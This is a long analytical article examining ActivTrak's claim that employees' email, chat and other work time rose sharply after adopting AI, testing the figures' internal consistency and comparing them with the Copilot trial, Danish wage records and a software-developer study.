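A small amount of recorded AI use could still have a large effect on work. A one-minute prompt can produce a ten-page draft that takes an hour to check, and everyone who receives the draft has to read it too. AI built into other software would also make actual use higher than recorded. But the effect could be to save work rather than add it, because the same prompt could just as well replace an hour of drafting.

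ActivTrak has the records to check this. If AI leads to other work, people who use it more should generally show larger increases, and the increases should cluster around the hours when they use it. The March report doesn't break the subset down by amount of AI use. Its finding that every category rose also fits this explanation somewhat poorly. A chatbot could plausibly lead to more document editing or email, but it is harder to see why a few minutes with one would nearly double the time people spend in business management tools.

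### Who could enter the comparison

To be in the subset, a person needed recorded activity both before and after their adoption date. If ActivTrak required two complete windows, only people who adopted AI between the end of June 2023 and early July 2025 could qualify. That would exclude the earliest adopters, who probably worked disproportionately at small companies, since ActivTrak found that organisations with fewer than 200 staff took up AI fastest in the first half of 2023. It would also exclude recent hires, people who left within six months of adopting AI, and everyone at companies that had just installed ActivTrak's software.

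A complete "before" window, with 180 recorded days of no AI use, would at least screen out most people who used AI before monitoring began. Without it, if an employer installed ActivTrak in 2024, someone who had already used ChatGPT for a year would look like a new adopter the first time ActivTrak recorded them using it.

These conditions may not fully explain why the subset is so small. If 80% of the main sample used AI, that is about 131,000 people, and the subset includes one in twelve of them. Requiring a year of records around the adoption date would exclude many of the others. Requiring a minimum level of AI use would exclude more, and would also mean that the 10,584 people in the subset used AI more than the main sample's averages suggest.

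Everyone in the study worked for an employer that monitors its staff with ActivTrak. The company had about a million monitored users at the end of 2025, according to a release reprinted by TechIntelPro, so the main sample covers about a sixth of them. The 376 companies in the subset are about 4% of ActivTrak's customers. People who know their employer counts their active minutes have a reason to log more of them, but this would affect a before-and-after comparison only if the pressure changed between the two periods.

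The sample also leans towards office work, because the software only records activity on a computer. In Kemp's figures, 66% of US employees in jobs that could be done remotely used AI, compared with 32% in other jobs. Of the companies in ActivTrak's work-location sample, 47% were remote-first. The results therefore have little bearing on nurses, shop assistants or factory workers, whose workloads AI might affect quite differently.

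Adopters are not a random sample of office workers either. Kemp found that 69% of leaders used AI, compared with 55% of managers and 40% of employees with no one reporting to them. If the subset also skews toward leaders and managers, its email and chat figures come from people whose jobs already involve a lot of both. ActivTrak wrote in March that "high-performing employees are adopting it and doing more", which implies that adopters differ from their colleagues, but the report includes no measure of individual performance. It also doesn't break the subset down by industry, occupation, seniority or country.

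None of this biases the comparison by itself, since each person serves as their own baseline, but it does limit how far "AI does not reduce workloads" applies to anyone else. Even among the people studied, effects could differ widely from the average. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 9% of workers reported that AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. The 10,584 could include a similar group without any visible effect on the average.

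## What a 104% increase in email time means

Without baseline minutes, ActivTrak's percentages don't show the size of any change in minutes. A 104% increase means that email time slightly more than doubled, which would add about five minutes a day for someone who used to spend five minutes on email and about an hour for someone who used to spend an hour.

| Email per day before adoption | After a 104% rise | Added per day |
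|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 10 min | 5 min |
| 24 min | 49 min | 25 min |
| 1 h | 2 h 2 min | 1 h 2 min |
| 1 h 46 min | 3 h 36 min | 1 h 50 min |

The 24 minutes come from a sample dashboard on an ActivTrak product sheet, whose figures appear to be illustrative. The last row is based on a Microsoft study of its own applications. Steinhardt (2023) reported for an accountants' association that the most active quarter of users spent 8.8 hours a week reading and writing email, or 1 hour 46 minutes a day over a five-day week.

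The team on the sample dashboard spends 1.9 hours a day in chat and 0.4 hours in email, out of roughly six and a half productive hours. If its chat time rose by the published 145% and its email time by 104%, and nothing else fell, its productive day would grow by more than three hours, to over nine and a half.

People who already spent a lot of time on email and chat therefore can't have seen increases like these while still doing everything else they did before. Either people spent little time on email and chat to begin with, or the percentages don't describe a typical person's day. Altemus wrote that people spent more time on other activities after adopting AI, and "not just incrementally", but her evidence was the same percentages.

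### Chat, meetings and a 5% total

An outsider can still check the percentages against each other. As calculated earlier, if chat time rose 145%, meeting time didn't fall, and chat and meetings together rose only 5%, then before adoption chat made up at most 3.4% of what ActivTrak calls collaboration time.

In the main sample, collaboration averaged 39 minutes a day in 2023. If the subset started at a similar level, its members spent at most 80 seconds a day in chat before adopting AI and a little over three minutes afterwards. These figures are hard to believe for office workers at companies that use Slack or Teams.

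The lowest figure in the published range makes the problem worse. ActivTrak reported that every measured work category rose by at least 27%, and meeting software is one of its standard categories. If chat and meetings both rose by at least 27%, their total must have too. A hundred minutes would have become at least 127, not 105, however they were split between chat and meetings. The percentages therefore contradict each other if they all compare total minutes for the same people.

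The contradiction would disappear if the Lab had left meeting software out of the "measured work categories", but the 3.4% limit would still hold as long as meetings didn't fall. Leaving it out would also be odd in a study of how AI changes work.

Another possible explanation is that the software counts chat during rapid switching as multitasking. If the 39 minutes of collaboration consisted of 12 minutes of chat and 27 of meetings, the 145% rise in chat would bring it to 29 minutes, while the 5% rise in collaboration would bring that total to only 41. If meetings stayed at 27 minutes, 14 minutes of chat would count as collaboration and the other 15 as multitasking. This is plausible for people who answer messages between other tasks.

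It becomes implausible if meetings also rose 27%, because they would then take up 34 of the 41 minutes and leave only 7 for chat. That would mean chat outside periods of rapid switching fell by almost half while chat as a whole more than doubled.

Employers can also change which categories count as collaboration, but including email or document editing would only add more categories that rose at least 27%.

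### Fitting a 27% rise into the day

By the same arithmetic, if the measured categories together made up all productive time, productive time must also have risen by at least 27%. In the main sample, it averaged 6 hours 17 minutes in 2023, and a 27% rise would take that to 7 hours 59 minutes. The actual average in 2025, when 80% of employees were using AI, was 6 hours 36 minutes.

A figure of 7 hours 59 minutes is about an hour more than the average employee's entire screen time in 2025. It would leave 45 minutes of the average workday for lunch, breaks, phone calls and other time away from the keyboard. Because the two samples contain different people, this comparison can test whether the figure is plausible but can't disprove it.

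ActivTrak's other comparisons involving AI users show much smaller differences. Altemus found that in the first half of 2026, AI users logged 6 hours 34 minutes of productive time a day and non-users logged 6 hours 17 minutes. This 17-minute gap barely changed over three quarters. AI users would have had to start at 5 hours 10 minutes to reach 6 hours 34 minutes after a 27% rise, which would have put them more than an hour behind non-users.

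The figures from a year earlier are smaller still. According to ActivTrak's *State of the Workplace* (2025), AI users spent 17 more minutes a day collaborating than non-users, 8 more multitasking and 27 fewer on focused work, so their productive time was two minutes shorter overall.

The change in focused time makes a large increase even harder to account for. In its press release, ActivTrak (2026) reported that AI users' focused time fell by 23 minutes a day. If productive time rose by 27%, or 102 minutes, while focused time fell by 23 minutes and collaboration rose by two, then multitasking must have grown by about two hours a day. In the main sample, multitasking grew by ten minutes in two years.

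The measured categories may not have covered the whole day. ActivTrak never claimed that they did, and the Lab may have chosen only a few common ones. If productive time in the subset rose by 19 minutes, as it did in the main sample, and time outside the measured categories stayed the same, then categories that grew by at least 27% together took up at most about 70 minutes before adoption (19 ÷ 0.27), which is less than a fifth of the productive day.

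If the categories covered more of the day than that, and productive time still rose by only 19 minutes, then time in other applications must have fallen. That would matter for ActivTrak's conclusion, because we would expect such a fall if AI were replacing some of people's work. The claim that "no activity category decreased" would then be true only of the categories the Lab chose to measure.

### Averaging can make small changes look large

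Both tests assume that each percentage compares total minutes before adoption with total minutes after. If the Lab instead averaged each person's percentage change, which ActivTrak hasn't ruled out, the results could be very different.

If one person's daily email time rises from 2 minutes to 10 and a colleague's stays at 60, their individual increases are 400% and 0%, which average 200%. But their combined email time rises by 13%, from 62 minutes to 70.

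Averaging individual percentages could also explain the collaboration puzzle. In the next example, Dana, the invented payroll analyst, spends nearly all her collaboration time in meetings, and her colleague Luis spends nearly all of his in chat.

| Minutes a day | Chat | Meetings | Collaboration time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 → 4 (+300%) | 59 → 59 (0%) | 60 → 63 (+5%) |
| Luis | 59 → 59 (0%) | 1 → 4 (+300%) | 60 → 63 (+5%) |
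| Average of their percentages | +150% | +150% | +5% |
| Change in combined minutes | +5% | +5% | +5% |

Each of them has gained three minutes a day, yet the average increases are 150% for chat, 150% for meetings and 5% for collaboration, very close to the pattern that looked impossible. Narrow categories produce huge percentages because many people hardly use them. A broad measure such as collaboration time starts from a larger base for almost everyone, so the same gain is a smaller percentage.

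This method also tends to produce an increase when total time hasn't changed. If Dana's email time goes from 10 minutes to 20 and Luis's goes from 20 to 10, their total stays at 30 minutes. Her change is +100% and his is −50%, so the average is +25%. A person's time can fall by at most 100% but can rise by more than that, so ordinary fluctuations push the average above zero. With enough fluctuation, every category could show an increase even if AI had no effect.

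Ordinary fluctuation probably couldn't produce a 104% increase by itself. If email time rose by some factor for half the people and fell by the same factor for the other half, that factor would have to be almost four. Six-month averages for something as routine as email shouldn't change that much for most people.

A few extreme cases could produce an average increase that large, though. Suppose 106 of the 10,584 people, or 1%, went from ten seconds of email a day to just under 17 minutes, because they changed roles or had previously read their email on a phone. Each person's email time would rise by 9,900%. If everyone else's stayed the same, the average percentage increase across the whole group would be about 99%, but the average increase in time would be about ten seconds a day.

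The main reason to doubt this explanation is that ActivTrak's own products don't calculate averages this way. For example, they calculate AI minutes per user by dividing total minutes by the number of active days and the number of users. If the Lab did the same for email in each window and then compared the results, a few extreme cases would have had little influence. But then the 5% and the 27% would be inconsistent again, and the discrepancy would have to come from which categories the Lab measured or how it classified chat.

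### Unequal windows

Large percentage increases can also appear when the software has recorded more days after adoption than before. Someone who spends 30 minutes a day on email will log 45 hours over 90 recorded days before adoption and 90 hours over 180 days after it. The total rises by 100%, although the daily time is the same.

Such gaps arise easily in this kind of data. In its guide to Impact Analysis, a dashboard for comparing two periods, ActivTrak explains that a customer's data go back only to the day the tracking software was first deployed, or as far as the retention limit allows. If an employer installed the software three months before someone's adoption date, half of that person's "before" window would be empty. ActivTrak also advises customers to compare periods of equal length because unequal ones "can skew averages".

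If the Lab had compared totals, and the subset averaged twice as many recorded days after adoption as before, the published increases would mean the following.

| Category | Published change | Change per recorded day |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest category | +27% | −36.5% |
| Business management tools | +94% | −3% |
| Email | +104% | +2% |
| Chat and messaging | +145% | +22.5% |
| Highest category | +346% | +123% |

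On this reading, email and business management tools barely changed, and at least one category fell by more than a third. The reading would also fit the collaboration figure if the Lab calculated that figure per day, as it does elsewhere in the report. If chat rose 22.5% a day and meetings stayed level, chat would have made up about 22% of collaboration time beforehand, which is much more plausible than 3.4%.

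This explanation works strikingly well, but it requires two mistakes or shortcuts at once. ActivTrak would have had to compare windows with very different numbers of recorded days, and to report totals for the categories but a daily average for collaboration. Its description, "180 days before and after AI adoption", most naturally means two full windows. Even a smaller imbalance would matter, though. If the "before" windows averaged 142 recorded days and the "after" windows 180, every category total would rise 27% with no change in anyone's daily routine.

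Daily averages avoid this problem, but they depend on which days count. In an extreme example from ActivTrak's *Understanding and Troubleshooting Unusual Productivity Averages*, an employee logs 15.2 hours over five days, but only Wednesday meets the two-hour minimum to be counted. The software therefore divides the total by one day and reports an average of 15.2 hours a day instead of about 3.

Working on two devices can cause a similar distortion. In another of ActivTrak's examples, an employee uses a laptop to reach a virtual machine, and the report shows 15 hours for an 8-hour day because it adds the time from both. An employer that moved its staff to virtual machines between the study's before and after periods could nearly double their recorded time, unless it had set up the software to remove the overlap.

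Neither effect can explain the odd 5% figure, because both would inflate collaboration time about as much as everything else. They could add to the other increases only if they became more common after adoption, and there is no particular reason to think they did.

### The category that rose 346%

ActivTrak didn't name this category in the full report or the press release. In its blog summary, the company gave the increases for email, chat and business management tools but left out the range.

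Fortune (2026) still repeated the figure, writing that time spent on "every job responsibility" had risen by between 27% and 346%. But ActivTrak measured categories of software, and some of those are a very small part of anyone's job. A 346% increase would add 1 minute 44 seconds to a category that took up 30 seconds a day before adoption, but it would raise one that took up an hour to almost four and a half hours, which can't be the average.

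The category therefore almost certainly started small. If productive time rose by 19 minutes in all and no category fell, this one took up at most five and a half minutes a day beforehand (19 ÷ 3.46). ActivTrak's product sheet lists several categories that most employees would rarely use, such as analytics, developer tools, and HR and hiring.

New software could have the same effect. If a company bought a project management tool around the time its staff started using AI, recorded time in that category would jump from almost nothing. Late labelling is a less likely cause because new labels also apply to past use.

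The category could even be AI tools themselves, if the Lab dated adoption from the start of regular use. AI time would then have started low and risen steeply, and a 346% rise would not be unusual given that AI's share of people's hours grew eightfold in the main sample. If the Lab instead used a person's first recorded visit to an AI tool, there would be no earlier AI time from which to calculate a percentage increase.

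Time spent using AI could also have raised the time recorded in other categories. According to ActivTrak's documentation for AI Insights, a tool can belong both to the AI category and to another one, as a coding assistant might. The AI Insights dashboard avoids counting such a tool twice, but it was released after the March report. If the Lab's categories overlapped, some of the "additional" work could have been the AI use itself. The overlap couldn't account for much of the increase in email or chat, because few people use AI tools that would be categorized as either.

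### The numbers that would settle it

The second of four steps in ActivTrak's customer guide, *Measuring AI Impact on Business Productivity*, is to establish a baseline of current work patterns before expanding the use of AI. The Lab must have had such a baseline for the 10,584 people, since it couldn't have calculated a percentage change without one. ActivTrak also sells a dashboard, Impact Analysis, that shows the values for both periods side by side and gives the difference in the same unit, such as hours a day.

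A few more numbers of this kind would be enough:

- Productive time per active day, before and after adoption. An increase of about 5% would mean that the large percentages belong to small categories, that time moved from one kind of work to another, or that the method inflated them. An increase of 27% or more would mean that people's days changed drastically.
- Minutes per active day in each category, with every category named. This would identify the 346%, show how much of the day the Lab measured, and reveal whether meeting software was included.
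- The number of active days per person in each window, which would confirm or rule out unequal coverage.
- The change for the median person, the one in the middle when everyone is ranked by how much their time changed. If the median change in email time was close to zero and the average was 104%, a minority of users produced the result.

The Lab would also need to add a sentence on whether it averaged people's percentages or compared their combined minutes, and another on where it counted chat during rapid switching. Apart from the list of categories, all of this would fit in a table smaller than the one ActivTrak used to describe its four data sets.

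## Comparing people with their earlier selves

If ActivTrak's percentages are accurate, the 10,584 people's recorded time in email and chat rose after they started using AI. Other changes over the same year could have caused some of that rise, so the percentages alone can't establish how much of it was due to AI.

### What the design gets right

People who take up AI often differ from other people before they start using it. In Denmark, chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to, and users without encouragement earned 4% more. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) traced both gaps through official pay records and found that they entirely predated chatbots. Anyone who looked only at pay in 2024 could have wrongly attributed the gaps to AI.

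A before-and-after comparison, like the one ActivTrak made for its subset, avoids this mistake by measuring each person against their own past. Anything that stays the same, such as their ability, their typing speed or a boss who writes long emails, doesn't affect the result. If Dana, the invented payroll analyst, has always spent twice as long on email as her colleague Luis, that doesn't affect the change in either person's email time.

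The design can't remove what changes, though, and ActivTrak's two windows together span almost a year.

### What else changes in a year

Some changes affect nearly everyone. In ActivTrak's main sample, collaboration time rose 34% between 2023 and 2025. At a steady pace, that is about 7.5% every 180 days, the time between the midpoints of the two windows. A before-and-after comparison of typical employees would therefore show a rise of about 7.5% around any date, even if nothing happened on that date.

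Collaboration time rose 5% in the before-and-after subset, less than in the main sample. However, the main sample is a poor comparison group for people adopting AI, because it includes AI users and much of its membership changed over the period.

The same calculation gives a rise of about 3% for multitasking and 1% for productive time. ActivTrak didn't publish a trend for email, but everyone's email time would have had to quadruple each year for a general trend alone to double it between the two windows. Such a trend could easily explain the 5%, but very little of the 104%.

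Seasons cause a different problem, because two consecutive 180-day windows cover different parts of the year. If Dana adopted AI on 1 July 2024, her "before" window would run from 3 January to 30 June and her "after" window from 1 July to 27 December. If her office is busiest from January to April, her email would probably fall between the two windows regardless of AI's effect, and it would probably rise if she had adopted AI on 1 January instead.

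These errors partly cancel out among thousands of people who adopt AI at different times, but not if many of them start at the same time of year, for example after a January training course. The time of year can have a large effect over short periods. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial of Microsoft's Copilot, excludes the weeks ending 29 December 2023 and 5 January 2024 because people did so little work.

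A new job or project is harder to deal with, because it can prompt both the AI use and the extra email. Suppose Dana becomes the manager of six people. Her email doubles because all six now write to her, and in the same week she asks ChatGPT how to write a performance review. Her adoption date coincides with the jump in her email, but ChatGPT didn't cause it.

Some evidence links job changes to AI use. Between ChatGPT's launch and December 2024, Danish chatbot users increased the hours they worked in their latest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job more than non-users did. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may help people change occupation, or that people who have just changed may find chatbots especially useful. The second explanation would be a problem for ActivTrak. New projects and clients are also much more common than new occupations, and they don't appear in official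 records.

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) faced the same difficulty in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, which used browsing records from US home computers. A household might start using ChatGPT because someone in it is looking for a job or going back to college, which would change the household's browsing anyway. The researchers used each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to predict who would adopt it, and estimated its effect from those predicted differences in adoption. They found that ChatGPT increased leisure browsing and did not change the time spent on productive online tasks.

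A change in communication tools can also look like an effect of AI. If Dana's company gets rid of its desk phones in the month it introduces an AI tool, quick calls become Teams messages and recorded chat time jumps, even though people talk no more than before. In the Copilot trial, ten firms held most of their video meetings in non-Microsoft software. Dillon and colleagues left these firms out of the results on meetings, because any increase in their Teams time would probably reflect a switch to Teams. ActivTrak records both Zoom and Teams, so a move between them wouldn't distort its measurements, but a move from the phone to either one would.

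Finally, the "before" window may have been unusual. A consultant who is between clients has little email and plenty of time to try ChatGPT. When the next client arrives, email returns to its usual level, and the comparison shows a large increase. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It can also make AI appear to reduce work, because someone who starts using AI in the busiest months of an overloaded year will probably have a quieter six months afterwards with or without it.

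### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

A before-and-after study estimates the effect of AI with one subtraction:

- Estimate = adopters after − adopters before

A comparison group adds a second subtraction:

- Estimate = (adopters after − adopters before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

In this invented example, the comparison group consists of colleagues who didn't adopt AI, measured over the same dates.

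| Minutes of email a day | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Comparison group | 30 | 38 | +8 |
| Difference | 10 | 14 | +4 |

Someone who looked only at the "after" column would conclude that AI added 14 minutes. A before-and-after study like ActivTrak's would report an increase of 12 minutes. Subtracting the comparison group's change lowers the estimate to 4 minutes.

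Those 4 minutes are AI's effect only if the adopters would otherwise have gained the same 8 minutes as their colleagues. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. The estimate depends on whether the trends are parallel in minutes or in percentages. The comparison group's time on email grew by 27%. If the adopters' time had grown by the same percentage without AI, they would have gained almost 11 minutes, leaving an effect of little more than one minute.

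The second subtraction removes the effects of trends and seasons if the two groups do similar work, and of a change of software if both groups switched at the same time. It doesn't remove the effect of Dana's promotion, because her colleagues weren't promoted. For the consultant between clients, the comparison group would have to be other consultants between clients.

Subtracting the change in a comparison group can also hide part of AI's effect. If AI users send more and longer emails, colleagues who don't use AI spend more time reading them, so email time rises in both groups. Even among the Danish workers who had never used a chatbot, 4% told Humlum and Vestergaard that chatbots had created new work for them. Among teachers the share was 10%, mostly because of students' use of AI.

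### Developers with a target to double their output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study of software developers by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), shows how much the time period can matter. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured progress in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the company's code.

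The company's logs showed which developers used the AI coding tools Cursor and Claude Code each month, so the researchers could date each developer's first use. They compared developers' monthly pull requests before and after that date, using records from January 2024 to April 2026. Their main sample had 451 developers who adopted AI and 113 who never did. They counted all the pull requests each developer wrote, merged or not, because merging also depends on the reviewers.

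The study gives its results in log points, which are differences between natural logarithms. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the change in log points gives the ratio of the new level to the old. For a rise of 0.31 log points, the ratio is *e*^0.31, or 1.36, which is an increase of 36%. For small changes, log points and percentages are almost the same, so 0.05 log points is about 5%. Log points are convenient because a doubling (+0.69) and a halving (−0.69) add up to zero, whereas in percentages the same changes are +100% and −50%.

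| Monthly output per developer | Rise after adopting AI | Rise with calendar month allowed for |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 0.31 log points (36%) | 0.14 log points (15%) |
| Lines of code changed | 0.36 log points (43%) | 0.06 log points (6%) |

For the second column, the researchers gave each calendar month its own baseline. If all developers were busier in March, the estimate counts only how much more the adopters' output rose than everyone else's. This adjustment cut the estimated increase in pull requests by more than half and made the increase in lines of code too small to distinguish from zero.

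The first column already adjusts for one company-wide shift after the June 2025 announcement, so it isn't a pure before-and-after comparison. Without that adjustment, the rise would probably have looked even larger.

The estimated rise also depends on the method. It fell from 0.354 to 0.201 log points (42% to 22%) in a model that left out months without any pull requests. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI, gave 0.13 and 0.16 log points, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level.

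The smallest estimate may be too low. By early 2026 almost every developer at the company used AI, leaving few non-users for comparison. If better AI tools sped up everyone's work in the same month, the adjustment would attribute that gain to the calendar month instead of AI. The researchers also found that output kept rising as developers used AI more, which a single before-and-after step captures poorly. Their main estimate, which combines the initial jump with this later growth, is a 46% gain by April 2026. Output per active developer rose 109% from its early 2025 baseline, and the researchers can't say how much of the increase beyond 46% was caused by AI.

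The gains also varied with how much people used the tools. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. People weren't randomly assigned to these groups, and productive developers may simply use AI more. Even so, the pattern is a problem for ActivTrak's study, because its main sample averaged three or four minutes a day in AI tools.

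He and his colleagues also checked whether the developers worked longer. Active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11% of the total. The time between the first and last recorded event of the day grew by about 40 minutes. But the researchers warn that such measures "overstate any change in hours", because each additional pull request, code change or review leaves a timestamp.

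For example, a developer who always works until 6 p.m. used to submit her last piece of code at 4 p.m. With AI, she submits more pieces, the last at 5:45 p.m. Her recorded day is now an hour and 45 minutes longer, although she works the same hours.

ActivTrak is less exposed to this problem because its software logs minutes of computer use instead of isolated events. But the software soon stops counting when nobody types or clicks, so someone who replaces half an hour of quiet reading with half an hour of asking a chatbot questions will log more time without working longer.

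### The Copilot trial

Random assignment is the best protection against the new-job problem. If chance decides who gets an AI tool, similar numbers of people in each group will get a promotion, start a project or return to normal work after a quiet period. Microsoft ran such a trial with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. It covered 7,137 workers, half of whom received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts AI into programs such as Outlook, Teams and Word.

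Each firm could buy at most 300 licences at the time. The firms recruited at least twice as many workers as they had licences to assign at random, and agreed to keep the groups with and without licences separate for six months. Workers with a licence could choose whether to use Copilot. Some firms supplied job titles, which were mostly those of early- to mid-career office staff, such as analysts and project managers.

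Dillon and colleagues used Microsoft's activity records from before and after the trial started to compare changes in the two groups, as in the example above. They estimated the effect of being offered Copilot and the effect on regular users, meaning people who used it in at least half the weeks.

| Hours a week | Average before the trial | Effect of the offer | Effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
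| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Concentration time | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Teams meetings | 5.2 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Word, among people who regularly used it | 1.6 | No clear change | No clear change |

Regular Copilot users spent 31% less time on email, and the offer of Copilot alone reduced email time by 11%. Workers with Copilot replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they don't seem to have saved time by neglecting their inboxes.

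"Concentration time" here means stretches of at least 30 minutes in the working day without email. Unlike ActivTrak's focused time, it can include time in meetings. Regular users spent about 2.7 fewer hours on email during the working day and gained 4 hours of concentration time. Some of that gain follows automatically from the drop in email, and the rest came from dealing with email in fewer, longer sittings.

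The lack of change in meetings is more surprising, since people used Copilot most often in Teams. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers can reorganize their inboxes on their own but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting.

The figure for regular users needs more caution than the figure for the offer. Keen users may differ from other people, so the researchers couldn't just compare regular users with the control group. Instead, they attributed the whole average saving to the people the offer had turned into regular users. An average saving of 1.3 hours across everyone becomes 3.6 hours per person if about 36% of people account for all of it. If occasional users also saved time, 3.6 hours is too high.

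A 2026 revision of the paper points in that direction. According to Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, the revised analysis covers the second half of the trial, when the 80% of licence holders who used Copilot saved about two hours a week, or 17%. The average saving across everyone offered a licence was 1.4 hours, or 12%, much the same as before.

### Three hours of email, or nearly twelve

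Two papers from this research programme give very different figures for how long people spent on email before Copilot. The May 2025 version of the paper above gives an average of 11.7 hours a week. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, January 2025) gives about 3 hours, using data from over 6,000 workers at 56 firms.

Most of the gap comes from how the two papers define time spent on email. The January paper counts only the time people spend reading messages. The May paper counts sessions, which continue as long as the person opens another email within 15 minutes of leaving the last one. If Dana reads an email for one minute at 10:00, works on a spreadsheet, then reads another email for one minute at 10:14, she has spent 2 minutes on email by the first definition and 15 by the second.

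The estimated savings differ just as much. In the January paper, being offered Copilot saved people 12 minutes of reading a week, or 7%, and those who used it saved 31 minutes, or 18%. In the May paper, being offered it saved 1.3 hours.

Part of the larger saving may not be time saved on email. If Copilot leads Dana to read both messages at 10:00, her session time drops from 15 minutes to 2, although she reads for just as long, because the measure no longer counts her spreadsheet work as email. The January figure has the opposite weakness because it leaves out time spent writing. The true saving from the offer is probably between 12 minutes and 1.3 hours a week.

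ActivTrak's 104% depends on how it defines "time in email", which has no standard meaning. Its software counts time in the program a person is actually using, so it wouldn't count Dana's spreadsheet work as email, and its baseline for the same people should be well below 11.7 hours. A different definition can greatly change the size of an effect, but it is much less likely to turn a decrease into a doubling.

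### How far the trial applies today

The trial tested an early version of Copilot on people who were still learning to use it. Half of those with a licence used Copilot in fewer than 40% of the weeks. For the typical participant, only one close coworker had it, so the trial could hardly have detected whether everyone receives more email when half an office drafts it with AI. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of the Fortune 500 now use Copilot.

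Microsoft also sells Copilot, so it gains from any finding that Copilot saves time. Three of the four researchers behind the May paper worked for Microsoft, and its marketing team recruited the firms. But random assignment leaves researchers less room to choose a comparison that favors the product, and they published the disappointing result on meetings alongside the good one on email.

Newer trials have tested other tools in narrower settings. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a randomized trial of an AI assistant for customer service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Agents with the assistant served customers faster and received higher ratings, but they spent as long typing as before, so a tracker of keyboard activity could have missed the improvement in speed. The best agents responded more slowly in some stages of a conversation when they used the assistant.

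Another trial gives some support to the idea that AI increases communication. HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026) summarizes an experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams. AI with access to company knowledge made its users more central in their colleagues' networks, and specialists in particular became sought after. That could well mean more messages, as in ActivTrak's results.

Researchers at Harvard Business School have also registered *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a comparison of AI agents with standard Copilot at a large company. They scheduled it for ten days in February 2026. Because every group uses AI, the study can't show how work with AI differs from work without it.

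### Danish pay and hours

Humlum and Vestergaard studied a much broader group than the Copilot trial did. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers.

They then compared how pay and hours had changed for chatbot users and non-users since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They found no effect on either, and the data were precise enough to rule out average changes of more than 2%. In a 37-hour week, 2% is about 45 minutes. Pay didn't change even among people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day.

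Work changed even though hours stayed stable. Even at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, 12% of users said the tools had created new work for them. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or working out how colleagues should use it. When chatbots saved time, 85% of users spent at least some of that time on other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. This fits Gabriela Mauch's account that other work immediately fills the capacity AI frees.

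*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found the opposite. It surveyed a representative sample of Korean workers and estimated that AI reduced working time by 3.8%. It also found that workers took the gain mainly as leisure during working hours instead of producing more. Both results rely on workers' own reports of their time, so differences in the survey questions, as well as differences between the countries, could explain why the results disagree.

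The Danish study's official records may miss unpaid evening work, which could include handling extra email. Its survey also didn't record when each person started using chatbots, so the researchers measured everyone's change from ChatGPT's release. They doubt that exact start dates would have helped much, because people usually increase their use gradually. For the same reason, ActivTrak's adoption date may not help much either.

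### Whether these results contradict ActivTrak's

The three studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| | ActivTrak's subset | Copilot trial | Danish study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools | Those the software recognized | Copilot in Microsoft 365 | Any chatbot |
| People | 10,584 at companies that use ActivTrak | 7,137 at 66 large firms | 25,000 in 11 occupations |
| Period | Within 2023–2025 | September 2023 to October 2024 | Up to December 2024 |
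| Comparison | None | Random assignment | Users and non-users |
| Email time | Up 104% | Down 11% after the offer | Not measured |
| Hours worked | Not published for the subset | Not measured | No change above 2% |

The Copilot trial doesn't directly refute ActivTrak's findings. Copilot can summarize an inbox, while most of the AI time that ActivTrak recorded was in ChatGPT, which people may use to write more. The control group in the trial could also use ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had increased email equally in both groups, comparing them would not have shown the increase, and Copilot would still have appeared to save time.

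The Danish study covers ChatGPT, and its findings are consistent with people spending more time on email within the same working hours. But if paid hours stayed the same and people spent much longer on email and chat, the extra minutes must have come from breaks and other time away from the screen, unpaid hours, or categories the Lab didn't measure.

The other evidence is easier to reconcile with the direction of ActivTrak's increases than with their size. Counts's study of Microsoft 365 activity, which had a comparison group, found that heavy AI users took 7.1% more actions in communication applications. So a modest increase in communication is quite possible, and the Copilot trial may have missed it because so few people had the tool. But neither study suggests anything close to a doubling of email.

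The weaknesses of a before-and-after design also can't easily produce a doubling on their own. Adjusting for the calendar cut the developers' gain in pull requests by more than half, but halving the 104% would still leave 52%, an enormous effect for a few minutes of AI a day. New jobs, new software and returns to normal could add to the total, but they would have to be very common among adopters to double the average. Some of the 104% probably comes from how the Lab calculated its percentages. AI may well have caused some of the rest, but without a comparison group ActivTrak can't say how much, or rule out that AI reduced email while other changes hid the reduction.

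## Comparing AI users with non-users

The before-and-after result has no comparison group, but ActivTrak has compared AI users with non-users in the March report's figures on focus, the summer analysis and the October report. When the software records both groups over the same months, a busy season affects both. However, any lasting difference between the people in the two groups can look like an effect of AI.

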